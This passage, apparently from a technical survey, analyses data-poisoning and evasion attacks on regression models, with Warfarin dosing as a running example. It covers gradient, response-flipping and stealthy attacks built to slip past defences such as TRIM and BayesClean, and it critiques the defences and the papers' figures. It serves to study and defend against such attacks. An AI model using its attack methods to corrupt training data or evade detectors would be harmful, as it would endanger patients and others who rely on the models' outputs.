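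The statistical attack usually did somewhat less damage than the gradient attack, but it took about a tenth of a second on the house data, while the gradient attack took 337 seconds for ridge regression and 408 for LASSO. The statistical attack sometimes did more damage, beating the best gradient attack on LASSO by 11% on the loan data and the gradient attacks on ridge regression by 40% on the PDF files. A method that uses much less information should not beat an optimal attack, so these results suggest that the gradient search often stops at a poor local maximum.

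Jagielski and colleagues also tested whether poison designed against substitute data still works in the real training set. The table gives the resulting MSE as a multiple of the MSE from poison designed against the real set:

| Dataset | Attack | LASSO | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | Gradient | 1.09 | 1.30 |
| Warfarin | Statistical | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Loans | Gradient | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Loans | Statistical | 1.11 | 0.99 |
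| House prices | Gradient | 1.78 | 0.48 |
| House prices | Statistical | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Most ratios are close to 1, so hiding the training data gives little protection if similar data are available. Both exceptions are on house prices, the dataset with the most features for its size. There the transferred gradient attack lost half its effect on ridge regression but became 78% more effective on LASSO. The gain again suggests that the original attack was far from optimal, although with only five runs it could be due to chance.

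### What the attack did to Warfarin doses

An MSE on scaled data is hard for a doctor to interpret, so Jagielski and colleagues converted their results into weekly doses. Before the attack, the median predicted dose was 30 mg a week, and the middle half of patients had doses between 21 and 41.5 mg. They then added poisoning points at a rate of 20% and recorded how much each patient's predicted dose changed, as a percentage of the original.

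They report quantiles of these changes. The table restates them as the share of patients whose dose changed by at least a given amount:

| Share of patients | Smallest change, ridge | Smallest change, LASSO |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31.5% | 37.2% |
| 75% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| 50% | 151.0% | 139.3% |
| 25% | 274.2% | 224.1% |
| 10% | 459.6% | 358.9% |

With LASSO, half the patients had their doses changed by at least 139%. The paper's summary says that half the doses changed "by an average of 139.31%", which misreads the median as a mean. The average change among those patients must be larger. The text also gives 359% as the highest figure for the worst-affected tenth of patients, but the figure for ridge regression is 460%.

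A dose cannot fall by more than 100% unless the model predicts a negative one, so most of these large changes must be overdoses or meaningless negative doses. For a patient on 30 mg a week, an increase of 139% means about 72 mg. A pharmacist would probably question one such prescription, and certainly would if half of all patients had them. Smaller attacks are therefore more worrying in some ways, although even at a poisoning rate of 8%, half the patients had changes of about 75% or more, which is still conspicuous.

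### Flipping responses to attack nonlinear models

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) studied smaller amounts of poisoned data and nonlinear models. The gradient method has trouble with large neural networks because the derivation above requires solving a system of equations with one unknown per parameter, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of parameters. The derivation also assumes that the analyst's fit is an exact optimum, which neural-network training rarely reaches.

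The statistical attack can be used against any model, but it had little effect on a neural network, whose MSE rose from 0.051 to 0.055 with 10% of the data poisoned. Müller and colleagues attribute this to the poisoned points lying in the corners of the feature range, where legitimate records are rare. A flexible model can shift its predictions towards the false responses there and still fit the other records. A linear model can't, because changing its predictions in one corner tilts the whole surface.

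Their remedy is to add records with false responses but features like those of honest records. The attacker has only a substitute dataset and doesn't know what kind of model he is attacking. For each substitute record, he calculates how far the response could move within the permitted range, and he keeps the records whose responses could move furthest. He then leaves their features unchanged and sets each response to the opposite end of the range. For example, the record of a patient on a very low dose keeps the same features but now lists the highest permitted dose.

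If the attacker in the running example plants two points this way, using the five clean points as his substitute data, he picks (0,4) and (4,0). Without any optimisation, this lowers the OLS slope to 0.11 and raises the MSE on the clean points to 1.58.

Müller and colleagues tested the attack on 26 datasets and seven regression methods, three of them nonlinear. At a poisoning rate of 4%, the MSE of most methods doubled. On the Warfarin data they planted only 2% and measured the mean absolute error together with the share of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one:

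| Method | Error, clean | Error, 2% poison | Fall in acceptable doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | 22.3% |
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 22.3% |
| Kernel ridge (nonlinear) | 8.41 | 10.98 | 21.1% |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 11.4% |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | None |

These changes are far smaller than those in the 2018 case study, so an unnoticed attack is more plausible. Roughly a fifth of the patients who would have received an acceptable dose no longer do, but the model as a whole still looks usable.

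The attack barely affected Huber regression. The flipped records have huge residuals but the features of real patients, so the Huber loss limits their influence as intended. Keeping the features ordinary makes the attack more general, but it gives up the leverage that defeats Huber regression.

### Maximising dispersion

*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) changes the attacker's objective instead. In the 2018 attack, W is computed only on clean records. The new attack also includes the planted points' residuals, and maximises the gap between the total loss after poisoning and the loss expected if the added points had resembled the clean ones. The attacker aims to make the training set so scattered that the fit looks poor and the owner loses confidence in it. The gradient calculation is otherwise the same.

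At 20% poisoning, they report an MSE about 1.1 to 4 times that of the 2018 attack across all four linear methods and all four of their datasets. But they appear to measure this MSE on the poisoned training set, so it includes the planted points' residuals. This favours an attack designed to maximise that MSE.

Two points from the running example show why the difference matters. Both (4,0) and (2,−2) lie 4 below the clean line. Planting (4,0) gives a total squared error of 10 over all six points, and planting (2,−2) gives 13.3, so an attacker who wants dispersion prefers (2,−2). But (2,−2) raises the MSE on the clean points to only 0.44, compared with 0.75 for (4,0), because most of the error it adds is on the planted point itself, where it harms no patient.

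For the house, loan and Warfarin data, one table gives error figures for three regression methods at 20% poisoning, and another gives the same figures for LASSO at 4%, 12% and 20%. At least one set of labels must be wrong, so the experiments don't establish that the dispersion attack damages predictions on new data more than its predecessor does.

### Steering one coefficient

Many people fit regressions to learn how one quantity relates to another rather than to make predictions. A health researcher may care only about the weight on a single feature, and an attacker may want to make that feature look irrelevant or reverse its apparent effect. Li, Lai and Cui, in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, work out how to do this by adding one data point.

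Their attacker sees the whole dataset and has an energy budget η, which limits the length of the vector containing the planted point's features and response. They start from the same update formula as above, without an intercept. The change in coefficient i is then a ratio of two quadratic expressions in the planted values. This problem can be converted into a form with an exact solution, although such problems are usually hard. The solution comes from one eigenvector of a matrix computed from the data, so the attacker needs no gradient steps and cannot get stuck in a local maximum.

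A case with one feature shows the trade-off. Suppose the squares of the feature values sum to 1, the clean coefficient is 0 and η = 1. A planted point (x, y) moves the coefficient to xy/(1 + x²). A larger x gives the point more leverage but leaves less of the budget for the response y. The coefficient moves furthest, from 0 to 0.35, when x² = 1/3 and y² = 2/3.

Li and colleagues used the method on a regression that predicted 536 daily returns of the Istanbul Stock Exchange from seven international indexes. One added point with η = 0.2 greatly enlarged the fourth coefficient and did much better than the best of 10,000 random points with the same budget. But the sixth and seventh coefficients also changed noticeably, which might alert an analyst who remembers the earlier fit.

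They therefore add a penalty for moving the other coefficients. They solve the resulting problem, which involves fourth-degree polynomials, with a sum-of-squares method related to those in the previous section. With η = 1, one point reduced the sixth coefficient to zero and left the others unchanged. Gradient search on the same kind of objective depended strongly on its starting point. When they tried to enlarge the fourth coefficient, only the best of 100 random starts came close to the exact method.

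Such precision is possible because, by the update formula, the coefficients move in the direction (XᵀX)⁻¹x, where x is the planted feature vector. If the attacker makes x proportional to column i of XᵀX, the matrices cancel and only coefficient i moves. The point (3,1) in the running example meets this condition for the slope, so it changed the fit from y = x to y = 0.846x and left the intercept at zero.

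A single point with so much influence may look like an outlier, and in the stock data it did. Li and colleagues avoid this by replacing the point with K copies and dividing every value by √K. The fit depends on the planted points only through sums of products such as x², xy and y², and K products, each 1/K the original size, add up to the same total. With K = 16, each copy's values are a quarter of the originals, and in the paper's scatter plots the copies lie among the honest data. The poisoning rate rises from about 0.2% to 2.9%, but the coefficients are exactly the same.

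The trick is exact only for models without an intercept, because an attacker cannot shrink the constant 1 that an intercept adds to each feature vector. If the data are centred on zero, the attacker can make the trick exact again by reversing the signs of all the other values in half the copies, so that they average to zero. An analyst who screens for outliers one record at a time would then find little.

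Li and colleagues also consider an attacker who alters existing records by adding a multiple of one fixed pattern to each record's features. The multiple can vary from record to record, so the attacker can change a single entry, overwrite a feature or delete a record's features. The budget limits the overall size of the alteration. If it exceeds the smallest singular value of the feature matrix, the attacker can make a coefficient as large as he likes. This singular value measures how close some combination of features is to being zero in every record. An attacker with that much budget can make the combination exactly zero, and the data then no longer determine the coefficients. In the stock data the threshold was only 0.053, because international indexes tend to move together.

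A test of this attack used data on 1,599 red wines, with 11 chemical measurements as features and a quality score as the response. The attack targeted the weight on density, which was close to zero in the model fitted to clean data. The model fitted to the altered records predicted the quality of new wines extremely badly. Its error on the altered records was low, so an analyst who checked only the training fit would not have noticed a problem.

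### Simulated and real attacks

In all these experiments, the researchers poisoned public datasets themselves, with no one trying to stop them. The substitute data usually came from the same source as the real data, which makes transfer easier than it might be for an outside attacker.

None of the regression papers discussed here documents an attack on a deployed regression model, and those that call poisoning practical cite work on other kinds of system. Jagielski and colleagues list demonstrations against spam filters, network-attack detectors, software that generates signatures for computer worms, and classifiers of PDF files and social-media sentiment. Müller and colleagues write that poisoning has been observed in real life, but the two papers they cite concern malware detection and neural-network classifiers.

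Müller and colleagues offer some evidence about how an attacker could get access to training data. They report that 59 contributors supplied the Warfarin data, an average of 1.7% each. A dishonest contributor with an average share could therefore have planted nearly as many records as their 2% experiment required, without breaking into any system.

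## Defences designed against poisoning, and attacks that resemble clean data

Along with their attacks, Jagielski and colleagues published a defence called TRIM. It needs no trusted records and assumes nothing about how the features are distributed. The analyst must supply one number, the count p of planted points, which leaves n = N − p records to keep. TRIM then works as follows:

1. Pick n of the N records at random and fit the model to them.
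2. Compute the residuals of all N records under the current fit.
3. Keep the n records with the smallest residuals and refit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss on the kept records stops falling.

TRIM is the alternating trimming described earlier, but it minimises the regularised loss MSE + λΩ instead of the plain sum of squares, so it works for ridge regression and LASSO as well as OLS. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that the method draws on robust statistics, and present the use of trimming for regularised models under attack as their contribution. In their experiments, TRIM converged within a few dozen rounds and took about 0.02 seconds.

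TRIM can also stop at a local minimum, and its result depends heavily on the random start in step 1. Suppose an attacker adds (10,0) to the five clean points on y = x, and the analyst knows that p = 1. There are six possible starting sets of five points. If TRIM starts from the set that leaves out the planted point, it finds y = x. From any of the other five, it ends up keeping the planted point, discarding a clean point and fitting a line with a negative slope.

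### The 2018 comparison

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM against their strongest gradient attacks on the Warfarin, loan and house-price data. They report that its MSE for ridge and LASSO was at most 1% higher than the unpoisoned model's in every case, and 6.4% lower for LASSO on house prices.

The older methods did much worse. On house prices, the attack multiplied the MSE of ridge regression by 60. Huber regression's MSE was 3.28 times that of the undefended ridge model. RANSAC helped, but its error was still 4.66 times that of the clean model. Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), a method from spam filtering, fits the model with and without each record and drops records that make it worse on a small validation sample. Its error was 18% higher than that of the undefended model. RONI works poorly when each planted point does little harm alone, and its validation sample may also contain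 poisoned records.

Jagielski and colleagues attribute these failures to their planted points being inliers, with a distribution similar to the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because TRIM finds planted points by their large residuals, so any that it removed must have had responses far from the pattern of the clean data. Many were leverage points with extreme responses, which Huber's loss does not protect against.

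Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2020) found a problem with the TRIM result in *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks*. The published code appended the planted records after the clean ones and started TRIM from the first n rows, which were exactly the clean data. The experiment therefore showed only that TRIM stayed close to the right answer when it started there, and the "within 1%" figure is best read that way. When Weerasinghe and colleagues shuffled the rows first, TRIM still reduced the error on four of their five datasets, but on the fifth it was up to 32% worse than no defence. They were promoting a rival method, but anyone can check their claim against the code.

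### TRIM's error bound

TRIM comes with a theorem that holds for any planted points at all. Let a = p/n be the ratio of planted to clean records, with a < 1, and let θ̂ be the best possible solution to the trimming problem. Then there is a set D′ of (1 − a)n clean records for which

MSE(D′, θ̂) ≤ (1 + a/(1 − a)) × L(clean data, θ*)

where θ* is the model fitted to the clean data alone. The proof is short:

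1. The clean records are one of the sets that TRIM could have kept. The best solution's loss on its own n records is therefore no higher than L(clean data, θ*).
2. At most p of those n records are planted, so at least n − p = (1 − a)n are clean.
3. The total squared error on these clean records cannot exceed the total on all n kept records. Averaging it over (1 − a)n records instead of n multiplies the bound by 1/(1 − a), which equals 1 + a/(1 − a).

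Jagielski and colleagues state that the factor is at most 1.25 for a up to 0.2. But their experiments go up to a poisoning rate ε of 20%, where a is 0.25 and the factor is 1.33. The factor equals (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which reaches 1.75 when ε is 30% and 3 when it is 40%.

A larger weakness is that the theorem covers only some of the clean records. Suppose 80 of a clinic's 100 patients need 5 mg of a drug, and the other 20 carry a genetic variant and need 3 mg. An attacker adds 20 records of carriers on 7 mg, so a = 0.2. TRIM must discard 20 of the 120 records. It can fit the rest perfectly by discarding either the planted records or those of the real carriers, so both choices are global optima. If it discards the real carriers, the model gives every carrier 4 mg too much, and the MSE on the clean data is 3.2. The theorem still holds, because the model has no error on the other 80 patients, whose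 records are exactly (1 − a)n of the clean ones.

Jagielski and colleagues argue that the error on D′ should be close to the error on all the clean data when a is small. That would be reasonable if D′ were a random sample, but the attacker influences which clean records it leaves out. The theorems in the section on guarantees avoid this problem by assuming a limit on how much a small group of clean records can matter, which TRIM's theorem does not assume.

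The theorem also describes the global optimum, which the algorithm may not find. For ridge and LASSO, the right-hand side includes the penalty on the weights, so the bound can be even looser.

### When the poisoning rate is unknown

In practice, an analyst does not know p. Müller and colleagues used their response-flipping attack to poison the Warfarin, loan and house-price data at a rate of 4%, then ran TRIM with assumed rates between 0 and 10%. Test error was lowest when the assumed rate was correct. When it was too low, TRIM left poisoned records in the data, and when it was too high, TRIM removed clean records that the model needed.

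Cross-validation can't determine the poisoning rate, because the records held back for validation may be poisoned too. Müller and colleagues' method, iTrim, uses the training loss instead. It runs TRIM at a series of assumed rates from zero up to a maximum. While poison remains, each increase in the rate removes points with huge residuals, and the training loss falls steeply. Once the poison is gone, further trimming removes only clean points, and the loss barely changes. iTrim picks the first rate at which the loss falls by less than a threshold, which they set at 0.001 for responses scaled to between 0 and 1.

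On the same 26 datasets as before, iTrim did consistently better than TRIM, especially when the true poisoning rate was far below 14%, which was the rate assumed for TRIM and the maximum set for iTrim. On the Warfarin data with 2% poison, the median error across the seven methods was 8.49 without poison, 11.07 with it and 8.51 after iTrim. The share of patients with acceptable doses also returned to its original level. A run took 1.6 minutes on average.

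But iTrim relies on a sharp bend in the training loss. The flipping attack produces one because its false responses are so extreme, whereas a milder attack may not. With their settings, iTrim tries rates about 2.8 percentage points apart. Removing 2.8% of the records lowers the training MSE by less than 0.001 if their residuals are below about 0.2. Most of the clean models had an MSE near 0.003, which corresponds to a typical residual of 0.055. iTrim might therefore stop before removing planted records with more than three times the usual error.

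### Proda and weighting by local dimension

Proda, the defence that Wen and colleagues proposed alongside their dispersion attack, deals with TRIM's dependence on its starting point. It draws many small groups of records at random and fits a model to each. It then refits each model to the records on which it has the lowest errors, and returns the refitted model with the lowest MSE. One group free of poison is enough to provide a clean starting point. Proda combines RANSAC's random sampling with a single round of trimming.

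Proda also has RANSAC's difficulty with many features. At a poisoning rate of 20%, a group of five records is clean with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. With about 29 groups, the chance that none is clean falls below 1 in 100,000. But five records cannot determine a model with 88 features. A group of 89 could, but at the same poisoning rate it would take about five billion groups to reach the same chance. The user must also specify how many records Proda keeps.

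Weerasinghe and colleagues avoid fixing a number of records to discard. They give every record a weight between 0 and 1 and minimise the weighted sum of squares. The weight depends on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure of how quickly a point's neighbours accumulate with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle takes in four times as many points, and in a solid ball it takes in eight times as many, so the growth rate reveals the dimension. For a record whose k nearest neighbours lie at distances r₁ to r_k, the estimate is

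LID = −1 / average of log(rᵢ/r_k)

They then divide the average LID of the record's neighbours by its own LID. In their house-price data, this ratio tended to be higher for planted records than for honest ones, though the two ranges overlapped. The main version of the defence scales the ratio to a value v between 0 and 1 and sets the weight to 1 − √(2v − v²). This penalty is severe, since a record with v = 0.1 already loses 44% of its weight. Another version estimates how likely each ratio is for honest and for planted records, so the defender must know what both kinds look like.

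The table shows the change in MSE compared with undefended ridge regression for the gradient attack that starts from rounded responses, averaged over poisoning rates up to 20%. The radio data come from a simulated network in which the model estimates how likely a transmitter is to be hostile.

| Defence | House prices (274 features) | Loans (88) | Radio (111) | Power grid (12) | Computers (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
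| LID, both distributions known | −87% | −8% | −21% | −4% | −81% |
| LID, nothing known | −67% | −12% | 0% | −3% | −76% |
| TRIM, rows shuffled | −38% | −2% | +32% | −7% | −86% |
| RANSAC | +53% | +33% | +20% | −6% | −70% |
| Huber | +100% | +22% | +29% | −7% | −36% |

The two classical methods made things worse on all three datasets with many features and helped on both datasets with few. That supports the 2018 finding and suggests when it applies. (Weerasinghe and colleagues write that the attack raised the undefended error on house prices by 25.6%. A defence could hardly then cut the error by 87%, so they probably mean a factor.)

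The reason the LID ratio works is less clear. An isolated point's neighbours are all about equally far away, so the logarithms are close to zero, its LID is high and its ratio is low. In the running example, with k = 3, the planted point (10,0) has a ratio of 0.15 and every clean point has a ratio of about 1, so the defence would give the planted point full weight. Six points are far too few for a method meant to use at least ten neighbours, but the arithmetic is the same for any isolated point. The planted records in the experiments may have had high ratios because they lay close together in the corners of the feature range. An attacker who spread his points out might get past the defence.

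### Certified regression

The defences described so far are all designed to identify planted records. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) instead limits how much any record can change a prediction. In the simplest version, the analyst splits the training records into separate groups, fits one model to each group and takes the median of their predictions. Each record's group depends only on that record's contents, so an added record affects just one model.

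Suppose a clinic fits nine models, each on a separate group of records, and all nine recommend between 4 and 6 mg for a patient. To push the median above 6 mg, an attacker must corrupt at least five models, which takes at least five added records. With four or fewer, the median is certain to stay between 4 and 6 mg. If two of the uncorrupted models already recommend more than 6 mg, the attacker needs to corrupt only three others, and the certificate covers only two added records. Altering an existing record can count as two changes, because the record may leave one group and enter another.

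The guarantee holds whatever the planted records look like and whatever regression method the analyst uses. It applies to one prediction at a time, so a clinic could see which patients' doses are protected. However, each model is trained on little data. With 900 records, withstanding nine added records takes at least 19 groups of about 47 records each. Withstanding 36 takes at least 73 groups of about 12, which is too few records for a model with 20 features. Hammoudeh and Lowd report guaranteeing the accuracy of up to 50% of test predictions when 1% of the training set was corrupt, and up to 30% when 4% was.

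### The stealthy attack of 2026

The attacks used to test TRIM, iTrim and the LID weights all aimed at the greatest damage. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, argue that a sensible attacker would hold back, because an owner who notices poison may throw away the whole training set. Their attacker therefore solves

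maximise α × damage − (1 − α) × risk

Damage is the poisoned model's MSE on clean validation data, as in the bilevel problem of the previous section. Risk measures how easily a defender could spot the planted points. When α = 1, the attacker ignores detection, and as α falls, the attacker puts more weight on avoiding it.

A natural measure of risk would be the planted points' distance from the clean fit. But that would draw them onto the clean line, where they do no harm. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead use two copies of the clean fit, one raised by σ and one lowered by σ, where σ is the typical size of the clean residuals. The risk is the product of the planted points' losses under the two copies. For a single point that deviates from the clean fit by e, it is proportional to

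(e − σ)² (e + σ)² = (e² − σ²)²

This is zero when e is σ or −σ, so the hardest points to detect lie at the edge of the ordinary noise, where many clean records also lie. For a batch of points, each loss is an average over the batch, so the risk reaches zero only if all the points deviate in the same direction, and such points can still shift the fit while staying hidden.

The damage and risk terms can differ greatly in scale. In early trials the risk term dominated, and the planted points jumped from outliers to inliers as soon as α fell below 1. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore divide each term by a reference value, which makes the change gradual. They find the points by gradient ascent, differentiating through a limited number of training steps instead of the exact optimum, so the attack can be used against neural networks.

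Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training data and the model but not the defence. The attacker replaces between 0 and 45% of the training records with planted ones. Jagielski and colleagues considered learning close to hopeless when more than 20% of the records are planted. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues reply that many organisations buy their sensors from a few suppliers, so an attacker who can compromise one device can compromise thousands with little extra effort.

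They tested TRIM, Huber regression and Sever, the gradient-based filter, on four datasets: loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and appliance energy use. They used linear models on all four, and also a small neural network on the loan and heart disease data. They scored each defence by its gain, the percentage by which it reduces the test error of the undefended model under the same attack. A negative gain means the defence increased the error.

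At the stealthiest setting, α = 0.1, most defences had a negative gain. Huber regression did poorly at every setting of α, except on the appliance data. Even at α = 1, where the attacker makes no effort to hide, some defences helped only while the poisoned share was low, for example below 15%, and did harm beyond that. On the loan data, the defences generally did worse with the neural network than with the linear model.

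### Why a defence can make things worse

The clinic with 20 carriers of a genetic variant shows how this can happen. Suppose doses now vary around the pattern with a standard deviation of 0.5 mg. The attacker adds 20 carriers whose doses are all 3.5 mg, one standard deviation above the true 3 mg. By the measure of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, the attacker's risk is zero. OLS averages the doses of the honest and planted carriers, which gives a recommended dose of 3.25 mg.

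Given the correct number of planted records, 20, TRIM discards the 20 records with the largest residuals. The planted records are only 0.25 mg from the line, closer than the genuine ones typically are, so TRIM keeps them all and discards genuine records instead. Among carriers, the discarded records are mostly those with low doses, which differ most from the planted ones. After a few rounds, the recommendation for carriers settles at about 3.4 mg.

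Masking also gets worse as the share of poison grows. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that beyond some share, the fit moves so far towards the planted points that the clean points have larger errors than the planted ones. In their synthetic example with one feature, TRIM began to miss planted points at a poison share of about 24%, even though they had given it the correct number of planted points.

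Part of the negative gain, however, comes from how they set up the defences. Since their attacks went up to 45%, they made every defence that needs a rejection count discard 40% of the records at every poisoning rate. At a rate of 5%, at least 35 of every 40 discarded records are clean. Trimming by residual also loses more precision than discarding the same number of records at random. With normally distributed noise and no attack, the standard large-sample formula implies that a fit which trims 40% of the records is about as noisy as OLS on an eighth of them. For the Boston data, which had 253 training records and 13 features, an eighth is about 32 records. One would therefore expect a negative gain under a weak attack from this setting alone.

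Proda, which they tested in a second round, had a similar handicap. To save time, they gave it groups of only five records, on datasets with 13 to 88 features.

### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a defence that does not take a rejection count. BayesClean fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a variance as well as a mean. For a record with features x, the variance is

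noise variance + xᵀΣx

where Σ describes how uncertain the weights are. The algorithm estimates the noise variance from the data, poison included. It accepts records whose response lies within c₁ standard deviations of the prediction, flags those between c₁ and c₂, and rejects the rest. The model is then fitted to the accepted records.

Poisoned records that do not follow the pattern of the clean data raise BayesClean's noise estimate and widen the range of responses it accepts. BayesClean then discards fewer clean records as the poisoned share rises, whereas TRIM removes a fixed number of records even when those with the largest residuals are clean.

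In the tests, TRIM, Sever and Proda mostly did well at low poisoning rates and badly at high ones. BayesClean was competitive at low rates when the attack was aggressive, and it beat most of the other defences once the rate passed 20 to 30%, including against stealthy attacks. DUTI, which compares the training data with a small set of trusted records, also did well except on the Boston data, where it had only eight trusted records. With neural networks, BayesClean was again competitive, but some of the gains were negative.

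The constants c₁ and c₂ partly determine how many records BayesClean rejects, as a rejection count would. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set c₁ to 0.5 and c₂ to 1.5 for all datasets, and in their experiments they also rejected the flagged records. Since 38% of a bell curve lies within half a standard deviation of its centre, BayesClean discards about 62% of the clean records when there is no attack, more than the 40% that the competing defences were set to discard.

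The band is also centred on the poisoned fit. Suppose the poison has shifted the fit slightly and all the planted records fall outside the band. The honest records inside it are nearly symmetric around the poisoned line, so refitting to them undoes only about 8% of the shift. If the poison has quadrupled the estimated noise, the band is wider and refitting undoes about 77%. This is consistent with reports that BayesClean's gain sometimes grows with the amount of poison, but it suggests the method would help less against small, well-hidden attacks.

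They also did not test BayesClean against an attacker who knows about it. In the example with carriers, planting doses of 3.45 mg instead of 3.5 mg puts every planted record just inside the band. BayesClean then keeps all 20 planted records and only about a third of the honest carriers. The recommended dose is about 3.4 mg, compared with 3.2 mg from OLS with no defence.

As printed, BayesClean's rule accepts a record when |y| ≤ |μ + c₁s|, where y is the response, μ the prediction and s its standard deviation. This compares the magnitudes of y and μ + c₁s, when it should measure the distance between y and μ. With μ = 5 and s = 1 it accepts a response of 0, and with μ = −5 it rejects a response of exactly −5. The paper's description of the rule in words is sensible, so the formula is probably a slip, and anyone implementing BayesClean should follow the description.

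### How much damage a hidden attack can do

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that stealthy attacks get past the existing defences and still cause significant errors. Both claims depend on how one measures success. The gain compares the error of a defended model with that of an undefended one under the same attack, so it does not show how close the defended model is to the clean one. If an attack multiplies the error by ten and a defence halves it, the gain is +50%, but the model's error is still five times that of the clean model. If an attack raises the error by 5% and a defence increases that rise to 11%, the gain is about −6%, but the model is nearly as good as the clean one. The second case uses the figures for OLS and TRIM from the example with carriers who were given 3.5 mg.

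In absolute terms, hiding costs the attacker a lot. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues find that the error of the undefended model falls as α falls, on all four datasets and for both kinds of model. For OLS, the earlier formula for the harm from one added point sets a limit, because its factor h/(1 + h)² is never more than 1/4. The same argument extends to any group of planted points, so the MSE on the n clean records rises by at most

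(p/n) × (average squared deviation of the planted points) / 4

no matter how many features there are or where the points lie. The table gives this limit as a percentage of the clean MSE, for planted points that deviate from the clean fit by one, two or three times the typical residual σ:

| Poisoning rate | Deviation σ | Deviation 2σ | Deviation 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 3% | 11% | 25% |
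| 20% | 6% | 25% | 56% |
| 30% | 11% | 43% | 96% |
| 45% | 20% | 82% | 184% |

These limits apply to error on the training records. Error on new data can rise more when there are many features relative to the number of records. The limits are still tiny compared with the sixtyfold increase of 2018. An attacker who keeps all his points at the edge of the noise can do little to the average error of OLS unless he controls a large part of the data, which is hard to get. Larger deviations can do serious damage with fewer records, but they are easier to detect.

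The 2026 results show more clearly that stealthy attacks evade detection than that they defeat robust regression. The guarantees for robust methods already allow for such points, with an error that grows with ε and σ. The experiments also show that a defence tuned for a large, crude attack can do more harm than a hidden attack. An analyst with good reason to think that less than 5% of the data is poisoned would do better to trim about 5% than 40%, and to compare the result with an untrimmed fit.

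The average error can still understate the harm. In the 3.5 mg example, the attack on OLS raises the clinic's overall MSE by 5%, the maximum under the formula for that ratio of planted to clean records. Few people would notice this increase, but all of it falls on the 20 carriers. Their recommended dose is 8% too high, and TRIM raises that excess to about 12%.

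## Evasion attacks on a deployed regression model

An evasion attacker changes an input to a fitted model without changing the model. Regression models have no class boundary for the input to cross, so researchers have had to define a successful attack in other ways.

### What counts as success

Three definitions are in use. The most common gives the attacker a perturbation budget δ and looks for the most harm he can do within it. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, call this an untargeted attack. Its goal is to

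maximise L(f(x + v), y) over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ δ

where f is the fitted model, x the true input, v the change, y the correct response and L the loss.

Another definition counts an attack as successful if it changes the output by more than a set tolerance. In *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019) look for the smallest input change that raises the prediction by at least a fixed amount t. The remaining definition depends on the prediction the attacker wants. A targeted attack brings the prediction as close as possible to a chosen value, while what Heinrich and colleagues call a semi-targeted attack brings it into a chosen range. They consider targeted attacks the greater threat to wind forecasts, because an untargeted attacker cannot control the size of the error and may be detected if the forecast is absurd.

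Under all three definitions, the correct response may depend on the input that the attacker changes. Suppose patients need 0.05 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and a sound model uses that rule. If the weight in one record changes from 70 to 72 kg, the recommended dose rises from 3.5 to 3.6 mg. The new dose is correct if the patient gained 2 kg, but 0.1 mg too high if someone falsified the record. The table compares this model with a useless one that gives everybody 3.5 mg.

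| Test | Sound model | Same dose for everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Largest output change for a budget of 2 kg | 0.1 mg | 0 |
| Can the attacker raise the dose by at least 0.08 mg? | Yes | No |
| Can the attacker obtain a dose of 3.6 mg? | Yes | No |
| Error if the patient really weighs 72 kg | 0 | 0.1 mg |

The useless model does better on all three tests of robustness, although it is wrong for every patient who really weighs 72 kg. Whether an attack has done harm here depends on whether the attacker changed the patient's recorded weight or actual weight. The model's input and output are the same in both cases, so the harm can't be determined from the model alone.

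Most researchers assume that the attacker changes only the recorded input, so the correct response y stays fixed. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, make this assumption in their tests but admit that it is not strictly true. Heinrich and colleagues limit the attacker to changes so small that the correct response could not have moved far. Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, allow any change to a road scene, even a conspicuous one, as long as a human driver would still steer the same way.

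Nguyen and Raff also propose a defence that allows legitimate changes in the output. For each training record, they find the nearest other record and use the difference between the two responses as an allowance. They penalise the model only when a small random change to the input moves the output by more than this allowance. The defence suits data with little noise, but in noisier data the allowance mostly reflects the noise. For example, if unpoisoned doses vary by 0.5 mg around the pattern, the doses of two patients 1 kg apart typically differ by more than 0.5 mg, although the difference in weight explains only 0.05 mg of that.

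### The worst case for a linear model

For a linear model with weights w, a change v to the input moves the prediction by wᵀv. An attacker limited to changes of size at most δ can move the prediction by up to δ‖w‖∗, where ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm of the weights, the largest value of wᵀv over all changes v of size 1.

The dual norm depends on which norm the budget uses. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can shift every feature by up to δ. The best attack shifts each feature by the full δ in whichever direction moves the prediction toward the attacker's goal. This changes the prediction by δ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), so the dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ₁ norm. Under an ℓ₂ budget, the best change is proportional to w and moves the prediction by δ‖w‖₂, so the ℓ₂ norm is its own dual.

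Let r = y − f(x) be the residual before the attack. Afterwards it is r − wᵀv, and the attacker can give wᵀv any value between −δ‖w‖∗ and δ‖w‖∗. To do the most damage he picks the end of that range whose sign is opposite to r. The absolute residual becomes |r| + δ‖w‖∗, and the worst squared loss is

(|r| + δ‖w‖∗)²

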